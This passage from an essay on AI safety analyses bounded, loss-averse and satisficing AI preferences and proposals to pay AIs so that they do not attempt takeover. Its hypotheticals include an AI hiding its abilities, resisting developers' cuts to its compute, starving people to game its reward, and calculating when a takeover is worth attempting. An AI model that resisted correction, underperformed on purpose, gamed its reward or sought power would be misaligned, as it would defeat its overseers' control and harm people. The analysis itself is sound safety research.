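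Economists call a more familiar version of this the ratchet effect. Managers in planned economies had reason to hold back output, because a good year could raise the next year's target. An AI whose target followed its past results might hide its abilities for the same reason. The linear agent in the worked example wouldn't, because by giving up one unit it would lose 1 now and gain only 0.908 later.

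Loss aversion reverses this. Suppose the agent is linear except that each unit below its baseline counts 2.25 times as much as a unit above it, which is Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people. Taking an extra unit gains the agent 1 now, but the higher baseline then causes losses worth 2.04 in total. An agent that foresaw this would refuse the unit even if it were free, unless it could keep the unit for at least 81 periods.

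Once such an agent is used to having a unit, it values permanently losing that unit at −20.6 and gaining another at only 9.2. It would therefore do more than twice as much to keep computing power as it would have done to get it. Developers who wanted to take some back would meet more resistance than if they had never provided it.

Human-like loss aversion would also make an AI take risks when it faces a loss. Suppose an AI is used to 100 units, and its developers are about to cut this to 50. It can accept the cut or resist, with equal chances of keeping everything and losing everything. With Tversky and Kahneman's curve, accepting is worth −70 and resisting −65, so the AI resists. If the same AI had nothing and could choose between 50 units for certain and an even chance of 100, it would take the 50. In the earlier tests with imaginary money, language models were much less loss-averse than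 this.

An agent that values improvement might even cause deprivation to relieve it. Imagine an AI that runs a food bank. Its reward depends on how far people's supplies exceed what they are used to, on the same bounded scale as above, and never falls below zero. People are used to 50 units, so keeping them at 50 earns it nothing. If it withholds all food for ten periods, their baseline drops to about 17. The first period of full supplies afterwards earns the AI 0.96, and it could repeat this cycle again and again.

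Counting losses on the same curve would stop the AI from withholding food, because one period without food would then be worth −147. But even a 1% chance of that loss would outweigh any possible gain in a single period, so the AI might go to extreme lengths to prevent unlikely shortages. With a fixed baseline at zero, supplies of 50 are worth 0.993 in every period, so the AI gains nothing by withholding food, and preventing this doesn't require an enormous penalty.

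### Whether a satisficer stays one

Having enough doesn't always give an agent a reason to stop. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected result reaches a target, could easily turn itself into a maximiser. If the target is nine paperclips, a 90% chance of making ten is enough. A self-improving satisficer might find it simpler to rewrite itself as a maximiser than to work out a plan, and nothing in its goal counts against making far too many paperclips.

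Armstrong added to his post an example from a reader called BruceyB in which rewriting is the only way to reach the target. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and is about to go on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is only 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten, which raises her expected total to nine.

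Much of the trouble comes from setting the target for the expected result. A satisficer that wants an expected 10 units accepts the 1% chance of 10,000, since its expected value is 100. Another reader suggested capping the result itself. If nothing beyond 10 units counts, the gamble is worth only 0.1, and the agent takes the certain 10 units. Armstrong replied to a similar suggestion that such an agent is a maximiser with a bounded valuation. He is right, and that makes the design more stable, because if the agent became an unbounded maximiser, it would make worse choices by its current standards.

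A bounded maximiser has a different fault: it may never be certain enough. Armstrong mentioned that it might obsessively count the paperclips it already had. Nick Bostrom made the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips can't completely rule out a miscount, so it always has some reason to check again.

Suppose a bounded agent with a fixed baseline has 50 units per period, worth 0.993, and there is a 2% chance that someone will take everything away. Removing this risk would add about 0.02 to its expected value, while unlimited extra units would add less than 0.007, so the agent has more reason to seek security than growth. A ceiling on value deters it from seizing power only if the attempt is riskier than leaving things as they are. The agent would not try if the attempt had a 5% chance of failing and leaving it with nothing,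 but it would if that chance were only 1%.

Alex Turner's formal work, published from 2021 onwards, adds a reason to expect power-seeking even from agents that aren't maximising. Suppose an agent can go left, where someone will switch it off, or right, where it can reach any of three other outcomes. If its goals rank the four outcomes in a random order, a maximiser goes right 75% of the time. So does a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes it considers good enough, because each of the four is equally likely to be its choice. Turner's theorems cover many kinds of decision-making in which changing the agent's goal would change which outcome it pursues.

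The result depends on goals being spread evenly over the possible outcomes, which developers try hard to avoid. It also depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable options. An agent that always took the acceptable option with the smallest effect on the world would go right much less often. Turner himself has said he doesn't think these arguments apply to the real behaviour people usually call satisficing. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that meet "aspirations" instead of maximising, explores designs of this kind.

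### Giving an AI something to lose

Some researchers want to use the caution of bounded agents to make deals with AIs that have the wrong goals. The idea goes back at least to Carl Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (2011). Shulman reasoned that AIs with very different goals would want the same resources, so designers might influence their behaviour without first specifying human values exactly.

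*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, develops the idea in detail. Its model AI values wealth of w dollars at

1 − e^(−0.01w)

This is the valuation of the bounded agent with a fixed baseline, on a scale ten times as wide. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the world and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, it believes people are 51% likely to pay it as promised. An offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth about 10 cents a day. An AI with a linear valuation and the same chance of success would want an offer of more than half the universe.

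The same formula gives the smallest sufficient offer for other odds:

| Chance that takeover succeeds | Chance of being paid | Offer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 89% | 90% | $450 |
| 95% | 90% | No offer is enough |

The size of the offer hardly matters compared with how likely the AI thinks it is to be paid and how likely it thinks it is to succeed in taking over. The approach fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid, which *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges will probably be true of extremely powerful AIs. The hope is that weaker AIs could first be paid to reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

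More risk aversion isn't always better. The model AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10. An AI a hundred times as risk-averse would steal the $10, because that sum brings it almost to its ceiling. The valuation also has no floor, so a risk-averse AI that cared about human welfare might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. *Risk-Averse AIs* mentions that such an AI might try to make humanity extinct to rule out something worse, and advises against combining this valuation with a goal of maximising welfare.

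The proposal handles stability better than Armstrong's satisficer does. An AI with this valuation satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that each look good to it. Its willingness to take risks also stays the same as it gets richer. It would therefore have no obvious reason to abandon its caution on reflection, even though most people find it absurd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe.

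In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Alex Mallen instead proposes giving AIs what they already want when this takes few resources. He argues that most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so a stable society makes sure they have one. An AI might similarly have learned to want high scores during training. Developers could promise it a top score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. They could calculate the corresponding model update without using it, so the reward needn't affect the AI they deploy.

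Suppose this gives the AI 99% of what it could get by taking over, and it is 95% sure the developers will keep their word. It would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 94%. Mallen adds that an AI that no longer has to chase its score might do more honest work, especially on research that is hard for people to check. It might also get lazier, though developers could test for this.

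The main practical obstacle is finding out what an AI wants. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of rewards for answering a question about the American Revolution. The model generally denied having preferences, though in one of two attempts it picked a donation to charity. Those denials could be true, or training may have taught the model to give them.

### If the AI gets used to its payments

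Both proposals work best with a fixed baseline. Mallen worries that further training to make a satisfied AI work harder could cause "hedonic adaptation", so that cheap payments would no longer satisfy it.

Suppose the AI in *Risk-Averse AIs* has $394 and compares its wealth with a baseline that moves a tenth of the way toward its current wealth each month. The value the AI places on its wealth falls from 0.98 to 0.75 after ten months and to 0.02 after fifty. To keep that value at 0.98, the developers would have to add about $39 every month indefinitely.

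Whether the AI would still cooperate depends on how it counts losses. If losses follow the same curve as gains, a higher baseline multiplies every difference in value by the same number, so an AI choosing between an immediate takeover and its payments would be as reluctant to risk the payments as before. If the AI values no outcome below zero, then once it has got used to its payments it has nothing to lose, and even a small chance of a successful takeover would tempt it.

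One way around this is to deliberately give the AI a bounded want that is easy to satisfy. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests making it care about how long a tungsten cube stays on a particular desk. Each year counts about 21% less than the one before, so half of all the value lies in the first three years, and the total can't exceed about 4.3. One objection in the post is that training will make AIs crave reward anyway, so it might be better to strengthen that craving than to add another.

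It isn't clear that training could produce any of these valuations reliably, because developers can't safely train an AI on real gambles with the world at stake. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when prizes were at most $100, then tested it on choices with astronomical stakes. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly, which isn't enough for a safeguard that has to work the first time. The choices were also toy versions of a takeover, and a model that answers them cautiously might act differently if it had a real opportunity.

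Caution could even have a downside. A reckless AI with the wrong goals might try to take over while still weak, fail, and alert everyone to the danger, whereas a cautious one would wait until it was almost certain to succeed. But that warning would come with some risk that the early attempt succeeded. Paying a cautious AI to reveal its goals would provide weaker evidence at a much lower risk.

### One want without a limit

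In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that none of this is likely to hold for a superintelligent AI. They point out that people stop wanting oxygen once they have enough but go on wanting to make the world better, so someone with both wants is insatiable overall. An AI with many complicated goals probably has at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and that goal alone is enough to give it a use for everything it can reach.

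Their conclusion is right about what an AI would do with free resources, but whether it would take risks to get them depends on the most they could be worth to it. Suppose the AI in Mallen's proposal has another want that always calls for more but can never add more than 0.2 to its total. Taking over is now worth up to 1.2, and the minimum chance of success that would tempt the AI drops from 94% to 78%, so it is insatiable but still fairly cautious. If the other want is linear, even a weight of one billionth per unit is too much. With 10^20 units available, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would be worth 100, and no reward that is easy to provide could match that.

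Mallen acknowledges a related danger in satisfying an AI that is mostly easy to satisfy but has some ambition. Once its other wants are met, the ambition may guide everything it does. He compares this to a government that feeds people who are fundamentally opposed to it, which gives them time to organise a rebellion. The AI would still fear losing what it had, so it would be more careful than a purely ambitious one.

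Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend endless resources making sure the car was red and defending it against anyone with blue paint. This problem is serious for goals that an AI cares about forever, but less so for goals like the tungsten cube, because everything that happens to the cube after the first hundred years makes up less than a billionth of its total value. An AI with that goal would have almost no reason to build defences against aliens who might arrive in a million years, but it might still guard against near-term threats, for example by locking the office.

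They add that a satiable AI can still want far too much. An AI content with a single solar system might take ours, since it would start here. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival. So Millidge's condition that the goal be easy to reach matters as much as the ceiling, and the AI must be able to reach the goal easily with what people are willing to give it.
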